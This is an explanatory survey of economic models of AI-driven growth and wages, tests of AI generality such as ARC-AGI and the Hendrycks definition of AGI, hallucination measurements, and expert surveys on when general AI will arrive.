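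In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, so the automated share approaches 100% but never reaches it. Growth settles at a steady rate. Workers still receive about two-thirds of all income because the tasks they do, though a vanishing fraction of the total, are the expensive ones. An economy could therefore be 99% automated and still have fairly ordinary national accounts.

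Under complete automation, by contrast, machines can make all goods, so output is A × K, where K is the stock of machines and A is the level of technology. Machines can then build more machines without workers. If people invest a fifth of output, this adds A/5 to the growth rate, which is 10% a year when A is 0.5 and 20% when A is 1. Growth keeps accelerating as technology improves, but it is finite on any date. Aghion and colleagues call this a Type I explosion.

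In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite on a finite date. This can happen if machines do all research. New ideas then arrive at the rate K × A^φ, where K is capital, A is the stock of ideas, and φ measures whether past discoveries make the next ones easier (above 0) or harder (below 0). If φ is above 0, growth is hyperbolic and the explosion occurs. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that research seems to be getting harder on average, which suggests that φ is low and possibly negative.

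They also found that a Type II explosion doesn't always require complete automation. Suppose that σ is exactly 1 and that doubling the stock of ideas doubles output. Let α be the automated share of production tasks and β the automated share of research tasks. Output explodes if

β > (1 − α)(1 − φ).

If φ is 0, automating 60% of production and 50% of research is enough to produce an explosion in growth. Jones and Tonetti use a much more pessimistic φ of −2, based on earlier research. With that value, an explosion requires automating more than 70% of production, even if 90% of research is automated. Neither level of automation is enough if σ is below 1, because the tasks that people still do hold growth down.

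The published proof of this result contains a mistake, but the result still holds. Charles Jones has marked the last step as wrong in the copy on his website. He credits the economist Phil Trammell with finding the error and supplying a correct proof, and he links to another proof, by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

Aghion and colleagues' most serious objection to their own models of explosive growth is that if physical limits keep some essential process from improving much, it will eventually hold back even an economy run entirely by superintelligent machines. For example, computers became about 100 billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but power stations improved only modestly, because thermodynamics limits how much work can be extracted from heat. They add that economic growth hasn't sped up despite the gains in computing. This is good evidence that vastly improving one input isn't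 enough, but the computers of those decades could do only a small share of all tasks.

They also argue that innovation could slow down if AI made every invention obsolete almost immediately, because nobody would profit from paying human researchers for the steps that still needed them.

### An explosion that takes decades

Jones and Tonetti's sequel, a preliminary draft from March 2026, uses real data. They estimate that machines have been improving at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. If American businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, at least 87% of the later growth in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) would not have happened. With other values of σ, the estimate ranges from 57% to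 more than 100%. In a step they describe as heroic, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT how many tasks firms had automated each year.

They then let automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes can become infinite, but not until around 2060.

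Jones and Tonetti also vary how automation ends. In one version, 3% of tasks always need people, and in another, machines eventually do everything. With the slower calibration, growth looks the same in both for the next 75 years. After that, it explodes if machines do everything and sinks towards 0.5% if some tasks still need people. If they are right, nobody can tell in advance from economic statistics whether automation will be complete.

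Critics mostly object to the pace. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the wider disagreement largely to how seriously economists take bottlenecks.

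Jones defends the slow start in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Computers can invert a matrix (a common operation in many calculations) very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the steps in such work. This is a good reply to anyone who expects explosive growth from automating one profession, but it is less effective against someone who expects general AI by 2030, since such a system would choose the matrix too. The slow results depend on past rates of automation, and people who expect general AI soon are predicting a break with those rates.

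### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize, looked for signs of a singularity in existing data. He circulated a first version of the paper in 2015, and the final version appeared in 2021. The details here come from the revision, Nordhaus (2017).

His model depends on the elasticity of substitution between information capital, such as computers and software, and everything else. This differs from the elasticity between tasks. Weaving and dyeing may be poor substitutes for each other even though a machine can easily replace a person at either. If the elasticity between capital and labour is above 1, firms use more and more of the input that improves fastest. That input can also produce more of itself, so growth accelerates without limit.

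Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of substitution between capital and labor of 1.25, a constant workforce and capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, but wages grow by 200% in year 80 because workers get a tiny share of a very large total.

He then checked whether the American economy was behaving like the early years of such a simulation. He defined the singularity as growth above 20% a year.

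| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Unclear, since estimates are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth speeding up | No, it peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 |
| Capital's share of income rising | Yes, but on trend it reaches the critical 80% only around 2100 |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | No, the overall ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
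| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century from dominating |
| Hidden productivity gains in other industries | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The strongest evidence for this is that productivity growth has not accelerated. His projections for the two positive signs are weaker evidence. He extended the rise in capital's share of income in a straight line, at 0.47 percentage points a year, although his model predicts that it will speed up. In that model, if capital starts with 40% of income and the capital stock grows by 3% a year, capital's share rises at first by about 0.6 points a year. The measured trend is therefore close to what the model predicts for the early decades of an approach to the singularity. Nordhaus acknowledged that the trend could also have other causes, such as housing or measurement errors.

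Gradual trends may give no warning of complete automation. Nordhaus gives the example of an aeroplane cockpit. Going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. Data on the first change are little help in predicting when the second will happen.

### Acemoglu's 0.66%

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, asked a narrower question: how much will recent AI raise productivity within ten years? The paper first circulated in April 2024 and has been a standard reference for sceptics ever since. It uses Hulten's theorem, which holds that a small improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the size of the improvement times that part's share of the economy. The calculation has four steps:

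1. AI could do or assist with about 20% of the economy's tasks, weighted by their economic importance.
2. Using AI will be worth the cost within ten years for about 23% of those. This leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. On these tasks, AI saves about 27% of labour costs, the average from early experiments. Since labour is a little over half of total costs, the overall saving is about 14.4%.
4. Total factor productivity therefore rises by 4.6% × 14.4%, or 0.66%.

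The 0.66% gain is for the whole decade, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu's first draft had 0.71%. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on that draft, notes that this is not 0.71 percentage points a year, which the blogger would have found plausible. Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success. He lowered his estimate to 0.53% to allow for harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context. GDP would rise somewhat more because firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts his estimate of the GDP gain at 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years.

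In the next table, the task share rises first, then the cost saving. The third column uses Acemoglu's multiplication. The fourth column gives the exact gain if production needs its tasks in fixed proportions and the freed workers and machines move to other tasks. In that case, cutting total costs by a fraction f multiplies output by 1/(1 − f).

| Share of tasks affected | Cost saving on those tasks | Gain by multiplication | Exact gain |
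|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.67% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| 100% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 90% | 100% | 90% | 900% (tenfold output) |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | no limit |

Even if AI helped with every task in the economy, a saving of 14.4% would add only about 1.5% a year to productivity for a decade. That would be a large boost, since American productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, but not explosive growth. Explosive growth requires machines to do most tasks at almost no cost, and Acemoglu's simple multiplication doesn't work for changes that large. His method suits AI that makes some office work a bit cheaper. It was never meant for general AI, so his result isn't evidence of what general AI would do.

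Economists who accept the method have disputed the inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel made different empirical choices and, according to Jones and Tonetti, got a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. The 23% in step 2 seems especially open to question. It comes from a study of computer vision, which often needs cameras and custom systems, while an office worker can start using a language model in minutes. If AI were profitable for all the exposed tasks, the result would be the 2.9% in the second row.

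Another objection is that the calculation covers only savings on existing tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Acemoglu distinguishes four channels through which AI could raise productivity. His headline figure leaves out faster scientific discovery and new tasks, which offset automation's harm to workers in his model with Restrepo. Acemoglu replies that nobody yet knows which new tasks generative AI will create for people. This is a fair reason not to put a number on them, but it means that 0.66% estimates only part of the effect and the total could be larger.

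### Wages that rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define AGI as AI that can do every task humans can do, and ask what happens to wages on the way there. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines can handle more complex tasks. Machines eventually automate every task if human tasks have a maximum complexity, as the finite size of the brain suggests, but automation is never complete if there are always harder tasks.

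In one of their examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and tasks are hard to substitute for one another (σ = 0.2). The table follows from their equations, with output and wages set to 1 before any automation.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
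| 91% or more | 11 | 1 |

For a long time, automation is very good for workers. Machines are plentiful and people are scarce, so the tasks that only people can do become valuable. Beyond about 83% automation, so many workers crowd into so few tasks that they stop being scarce. At 10/11, or about 91%, some workers have to return to tasks that machines can also do, and from then on a worker earns exactly what an equivalent machine earns. The wage falls by about 85% while output is still rising or level. Someone who saw only the first 80% of this process would probably conclude that automation raises wages.

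With K units of capital and L of labour, labour stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), so building more machines delays the collapse in wages. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. With Korinek and Suh's main settings and no limit to how hard tasks can be, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year makes wages grow by 2% a year in the long run. Faster automation raises wage growth until the automation rate reaches 9% a year, and then lowers it. Above 18% a year, investment can't keep up and wages collapse, even though some tasks always need people. If automation is complete, wages collapse at any rate of saving.

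Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, two of them based on Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that AGI might arrive in 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks a year | Rise roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
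| Aggressive AGI | Complete in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, with an endless tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In the two AGI scenarios, the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. The scenario with a burst of automation is perhaps the most interesting one for AI that masters desk work but not much else. It shows that wages can collapse without complete automation, and that the collapse may not be permanent.

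The obvious objection to complete automation is that new tasks have always replaced the automated ones. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs are new combinations of old, very small tasks, so a machine that can do each small task can do any job made of them. Writing instructions for an AI model was a new job in 2023, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing a draft, reading the result and judging whether to try again. The reply is convincing if the small tasks include keeping track of a long plan and noticing when it has gone wrong. If AI does the pieces well but can't reliably combine them, combining them is still work for people. Nordhaus's related answer was that superintelligent machines would automate new tasks faster than anyone could invent them.

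In this "collapse", wages fall to what a machine earns for the same work, which isn't zero and can rise again. When Korinek and Suh's model includes automated research, better technology raises all returns, including wages, which is roughly why workers do so well in Nordhaus's simulation. Scarce land or minerals hold wages down. If they account for 10% of production, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and labor is no longer scarce after 25 years.

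Korinek and Suh also consider jobs that society chooses to keep for people, such as priests and judges. Enough of these "nostalgic jobs" could keep wages growing even after machines can do everything. Deliberately slowing automation could also benefit workers, but the economy would lose a growing amount of output.

The model has a single typical household that owns all the capital and does all the work, so a fall in wages doesn't make anyone poor. In the baseline AGI scenario, that household loses most of its pay but still gets much richer. A real household with no savings would lose the pay without getting richer.

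## 2019–2026: tests of how general AI systems are

Economists who model automation need to know what share of human work machines can do, but nobody can measure it directly. AI researchers similarly can't tell from a test score alone whether a model understands a subject. A model that passes a bar exam may understand law, or it may have seen thousands of similar exams. Since 2019, researchers have built puzzles meant to distinguish understanding from exposure to similar tests, and have tried to turn definitions of AGI into levels and percentages.

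### Chollet's measure of intelligence

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any level of skill with training data or hand-written rules. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years.

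Chollet instead defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For each task, his measure takes how far the system has to generalise beyond what it already knows, and divides this by its priors (the knowledge built into it) plus its experience. If two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same level at a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this measure.

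Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. He therefore made a practical substitute, a set of 1,000 puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. The puzzles use no language and assume only what young children know about objects, counting and shapes.

One of the public puzzles shows black grids with green squares arranged in loops and lines. In each answer grid, every black area enclosed by green has turned yellow, and nothing else has changed. There are no instructions, so the solver has to notice from the examples that green squares touching only at their corners count as an unbroken wall. The solver then has to give the right colour for every square of a new grid. Most people find the rule quickly. AI models usually receive the grids as lists of numbers, so a high score is little evidence that they can see.

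### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The best program solved 20% of the private puzzles in 2020 and about 34% in early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the next version of the test. Between those dates, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but this brought little improvement on these puzzles.

Scores rose quickly once the methods changed. The top score in the 2024 competition was 55.5%. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, scored about 88% at roughly $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, GPT-5.2 did about as well for $12 a puzzle, largely because it made fewer attempts in parallel.

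ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles, in which several rules interact or the meaning of a symbol has to be worked out from the examples. At first, the best models solved a few percent of them. The top entry in the 2025 competition reached 24% (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85%, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Chen's system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

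These scores measure skill at ARC puzzles, the kind of evidence Chollet had warned about. The 2025 winners trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%, and the score doesn't account for that training. By the 2019 definition, a child who solves half the puzzles without having seen any before may well be more intelligent than a program that solves nearly all of them. A 2026 result is harder to explain by the quantity of training. A model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Its developers trained it from scratch, so its score can't come from earlier training on internet text.

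### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in nine months

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competitions, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid and a few controls but gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan. Chollet (2026) found that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

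The scoring made the second number look worse than it was. The Decoder, a technology news site, explains that the score depends on the square of a player's efficiency. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI finishes it in 20, the AI gets 25%. If the AI takes 100 actions to finish, it gets 1%. AIs were originally compared with the second-best human player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how, in at least one level of one game, a single unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score under that standard, so the foundation relaxed it in April. The baseline is now the median person who completed the level, out of about 500 members of the public.

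Even with the easier baseline, the leading models still scored below half a percent in May. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 recorded attempts. In a common failure, a model understood what one action did but built a wrong theory of the whole game around it. Models also dropped correct hypotheses and kept wrong ones.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Developer's own memory features |
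|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Summer | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The two columns differ in what the model keeps from one move to the next. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. With the developer's features, it also keeps its hidden reasoning, and the software condenses long histories so that they fit. Chollet accepts such features if the developer offers them to all customers and didn't build them for this test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

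The right-hand column seems a fairer comparison with people, whose memories were not wiped after every move. The standard setup also gives some odd results. GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% with extended reasoning off and 17.5% with a little reasoning on. The foundation still thinks a real AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup.

With its memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI. Astra cost far more than the human players, however. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, which would be about $140 a game even if it had covered all 135 games, and it covered fewer. The human players cost about $13 a game.

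In March, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on the test would be real progress towards AGI, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported. The foundation stood by this in September and called Astra a step change, but said Astra wasn't AGI. The games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most of what people do.

It is also uncertain how far the skill extends. Developers have known the format of the games since March and could have trained later models on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a test on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, in which Opus 5 only tied with models it had easily beaten on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a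 less familiar way. This suggests that it was trained on similar games, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Nobody has published a similar check on Astra's much higher score.

Models took about five years to reach human-level scores on ARC-AGI-1, well under two years on ARC-AGI-2, and less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. Sarma and colleagues found that leading AI tests often stop being useful within two years of release because the top models all score near the maximum. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* likewise describes AI progress as outpacing the tests built to measure it. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It is meant to require new ideas, whereas the earlier versions only required discovering rules that someone else had made up.

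### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Chollet's puzzles test one ability that general intelligence needs. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Google DeepMind researchers including Shane Legg, attempts to classify whole systems by how many tasks they can do (breadth) and how well they do them (depth). It measures depth in percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's translations are compared with those of people who can translate.

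| Depth | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging: about as good as an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| Competent: at least the 50th percentile | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert: at least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers, image generators | None |
| Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
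| Superhuman: better than everyone | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None |

"General" here means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The researchers included the first row of the right-hand column as a compromise, so that they could agree that chatbots were general in some sense without saying the chatbots matched people. They regarded the second row as the level most people mean by AGI.

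According to Todd's spring 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, a 2025 update to the paper still rated the best systems "emerging". A later rating would be difficult because the grid has no list of tasks.

Suppose a model outperforms 99% of skilled people on 60 out of 100 tasks but falls below the median on the other 40. The model is a virtuoso AGI if "a wide range" means more than half of the tasks, but it hasn't reached "competent" if it means 90%. Current models have roughly this profile, so their rating depends almost entirely on the threshold. A reader of Todd's essay raised another difficulty, that human ability varies enormously with tools and time. For example, a mathematician can do far more with a pencil than without one.

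### Ten abilities from human intelligence tests

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing list of abilities, which it borrows from psychology. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, one of the field's best-known critics.

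For about a century, psychologists have given people sets of mental tests and studied which scores rise and fall together. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory summarises the results as a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities below those. Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten categories worth 10 points each, so a total of 100 means AGI.

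| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a friend's dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
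| Long-term memory storage | Name a person met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from sight and hearing, for which GPT-4 got no points. Most of the rest came from mathematics and reasoning. Neither model got any points for storing new memories.

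The assessment specifies tasks and leaves the choice of test questions open, so anyone can repeat it. The open choice makes it harder for a company to train on the answers, but it also means two graders could reach different totals. As of August 2026, the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd expected newer models to do better, especially on memory when they run inside software that manages their notes, but doubted that any would reach 100.

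Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses, an effect they call "capability contortions". A model that can't form memories can reread an enormous transcript before each answer, and one that can't recall facts reliably can search the web. Both workarounds make the system look more complete than it is, and the first takes more computation as the transcript grows.

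### What the percentage leaves out

A total of 90 could mean slight weaknesses everywhere or a complete inability to remember anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues point this out and recommend reporting all ten scores. The imaginary office system from the beginning, with its fixed memory, could score 90 and still never learn the card game. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a system can gain nine points for speed and lose only ten for having no lasting memory.

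*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that give more weight to low scores. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 on the four parts of working memory, for an ordinary average of 43.8. The paper gives a geometric average, which is the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, of 1.9. But a geometric average is zero if any score is zero, so the 1.9 depends on the tiny number substituted for GPT-5's zero. Substituting 1 would give about 19. The proposal does reflect how one weak ability can limit a system, but it replaces the arbitrary choice of an ordinary average with an arbitrary substitute for zero.

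Human diversity is a problem for both methods. A deaf person would lose most of the points for hearing without being any less generally intelligent. People manage with very different sets of abilities, and AI systems may too.

The list also omits six of the sixteen broad abilities in one standard version of the psychological theory, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). These are physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and bodily movement. Hendrycks and colleagues left them out because they wanted to measure the mind. They also treat AI that can do all of AI research, and AI that can replace nearly all workers, as milestones separate from AGI, which may come before or after it. A score of 100 would therefore not show that an intelligence explosion or mass unemployment was close.

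### Why sceptics think current methods will fall short

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level AI, partly because their errors accumulate. A language model writes one word-fragment at a time. If each fragment has a 1% chance of taking the answer off course, an answer of 100 fragments has a 37% chance of staying on course, and an answer of 1,000 fragments has a chance of about 1 in 23,000.

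The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and permanent. Models trained to reason at length often notice a mistake and go back to fix it. METR has found that they now complete many software tasks that take a skilled person a day, which would be almost impossible if the simple formula held. LeCun also argues, more broadly, that text contains little of what a child learns from watching and handling things, so AI needs an internal model of the physical world for planning. The evidence against this argument is weaker, because the most impressive recent results are in mathematics, code and small games.

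Marcus has argued since at least 2018 that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training and badly on others, and that they need to be combined with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules as ordinary programs do. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is mixed evidence for this view. It did well in unfamiliar games, partly by writing the rules down in a compact algebra of its own. When the testers let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting the movements of guards. Symbols were useful, as Marcus argued, but the network produced them itself without anyone having to design them in.

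In the AAAI survey of March 2025, 76% of researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce general intelligence, and they may also have been right. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose little with a 10,000-fold increase in scale but rose a lot when models were trained to reason. Developers have kept changing their methods since the survey, so progress in 2026 doesn't refute a claim about scaling alone, though it does make the claim less useful for predicting when general AI will arrive.

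### Confident guessing

Language models often invent an answer when they don't know one, which researchers call hallucination. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of asking a model which strategy won Napoleon's South African campaign. Napoleon never fought in South Africa, and a good answer would say so. GPT-5 got none of the four points available for avoiding such errors.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and lets them decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model either answers wrongly or declines. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88%. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 54 correctly and about 40 wrongly, and declined 6. Claude Opus 4.5 answered fewer correctly, 43, but also fewer wrongly, about 33.

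That gave Opus 4.5 a rate of 58%, 30 points below Gemini's. Such a large difference between two leading models suggests that how often a model guesses depends partly on its training. A model that never answered would get 0%, so the rate means little without the share of correct answers.

### Learning after training

The score of zero for memory storage is harder to interpret in December 2026. Models can now keep notes for much longer, and the jump from 62.7% to 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a better memory system can help within a single task. But these systems still work by giving the model more to read, and its underlying network does not change however long it runs.

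A perfect diary would only partly make up for an employee forgetting everything overnight. The employee could still do many jobs, but a diary that grew by 100 pages a day would have 25,000 pages after a working year, and the employee could only look things up by knowing what to look for. People also don't learn to judge a difficult client or write better prose by consulting notes. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting an AI system's network in response to experience. Genewein and colleagues also list continual learning among the missing parts, so the sceptics and a leading laboratory agree that it is missing.

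### Mathematics

The strongest evidence against the idea that language models only repeat their training comes from mathematics. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. An OpenAI system proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce a flow that breaks down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Genewein and colleagues also list a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*.

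These proofs were new, so memorising could not have produced them. In the spring of 2026, Todd still listed novel research as something AI did worse than human experts, but that is no longer a safe claim in mathematics. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, though, because a computer can check a formal proof, so a system can make thousands of attempts and learn from each failure. Faisal reports that the organisers of the ARC Prize make a similar point, saying that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally. Deciding which problems are worth stating, or inventing the concepts needed to state them, may be a different ability. Klainerman doubted that AI could do roughly this, and ARC-AGI-4 is an attempt to test it.

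### Is AGI already here?

By March 2026, Mark Gubrud, who used the term "AGI" in 1997, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had both said that AGI had arrived. Their case has become stronger since then. If a system can prove famous theorems and learn new games faster than most people, it's natural to ask what else it would have to do to count as general.

Todd answered that AI was still worse than almost everyone at some ordinary things, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine while customers try to cheat it, and learning from more than about a week of experience. Todd also argued that calling present systems AGI makes AGI sound less important than it is, because people who think it has already arrived, and see that the world looks much the same, may not prepare for systems that can do nearly everything.

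Some people reply that models are already intelligent enough and only need the right software around them. The results on ARC-AGI-3 support this more than Todd expected, since better memory features alone turned a mediocre score into a nearly perfect one. But none of the tests described here measures work like a bathroom renovation, which takes weeks, can't be restarted and depends on people who can be hard to reach. A model's failure at such work therefore wouldn't show up in its scores.

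Physical skill remains the most obvious gap. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is useful, but it means one failure in every 25 attempts, on a task where the parts and surroundings are known in advance. A robot that tidies an unfamiliar house must handle objects it has never seen, some of them fragile, and dropping one in 25 would be unacceptable. An AI could pass every test of mental ability without being able to do this. It would then count as AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, even though it couldn't do much of the work of plumbers and nurses.

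## Forecasts of when general AI will arrive, from the 2012 polls to now

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive come mostly from surveys, and the answers have changed a great deal. In 2006, at a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the workshop that founded the field, 123 participants voted on when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and another fifty chose "never", according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). In October 2026, the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and 22% thought that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026).

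### The poll of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom ran their own poll in 2012 and 2013. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They avoided the terms "AGI" and "singularity", which people associated with particular groups and opinions. They wrote to about 550 people in four groups, and 170 replied. Respondents gave the years by which HLMI would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. They also estimated the chance that, within 30 years of HLMI, machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The table gives the median answers.

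| Group | Replies | HLMI 50% likely | HLMI 90% likely | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| All | 170 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

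The overall date of 2040 is less representative than it looks, because it matches the median of the largest group, whose members were committed to working on general AI. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050, which probably better reflects what the field thought. Toby Walsh complained in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading experts.

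Few people in any group expected a sudden jump to superintelligence. The overall median estimate was a 10% chance within two years of HLMI, and no group's median was above 15%. The most-cited authors thought superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI was as likely as not, while the AGI researchers were nearly sure of it. This difference may be because the AGI researchers had thought harder about the question, or because people who already believed in superintelligence were more likely to attend AGI conferences, but we can't tell which from the poll.

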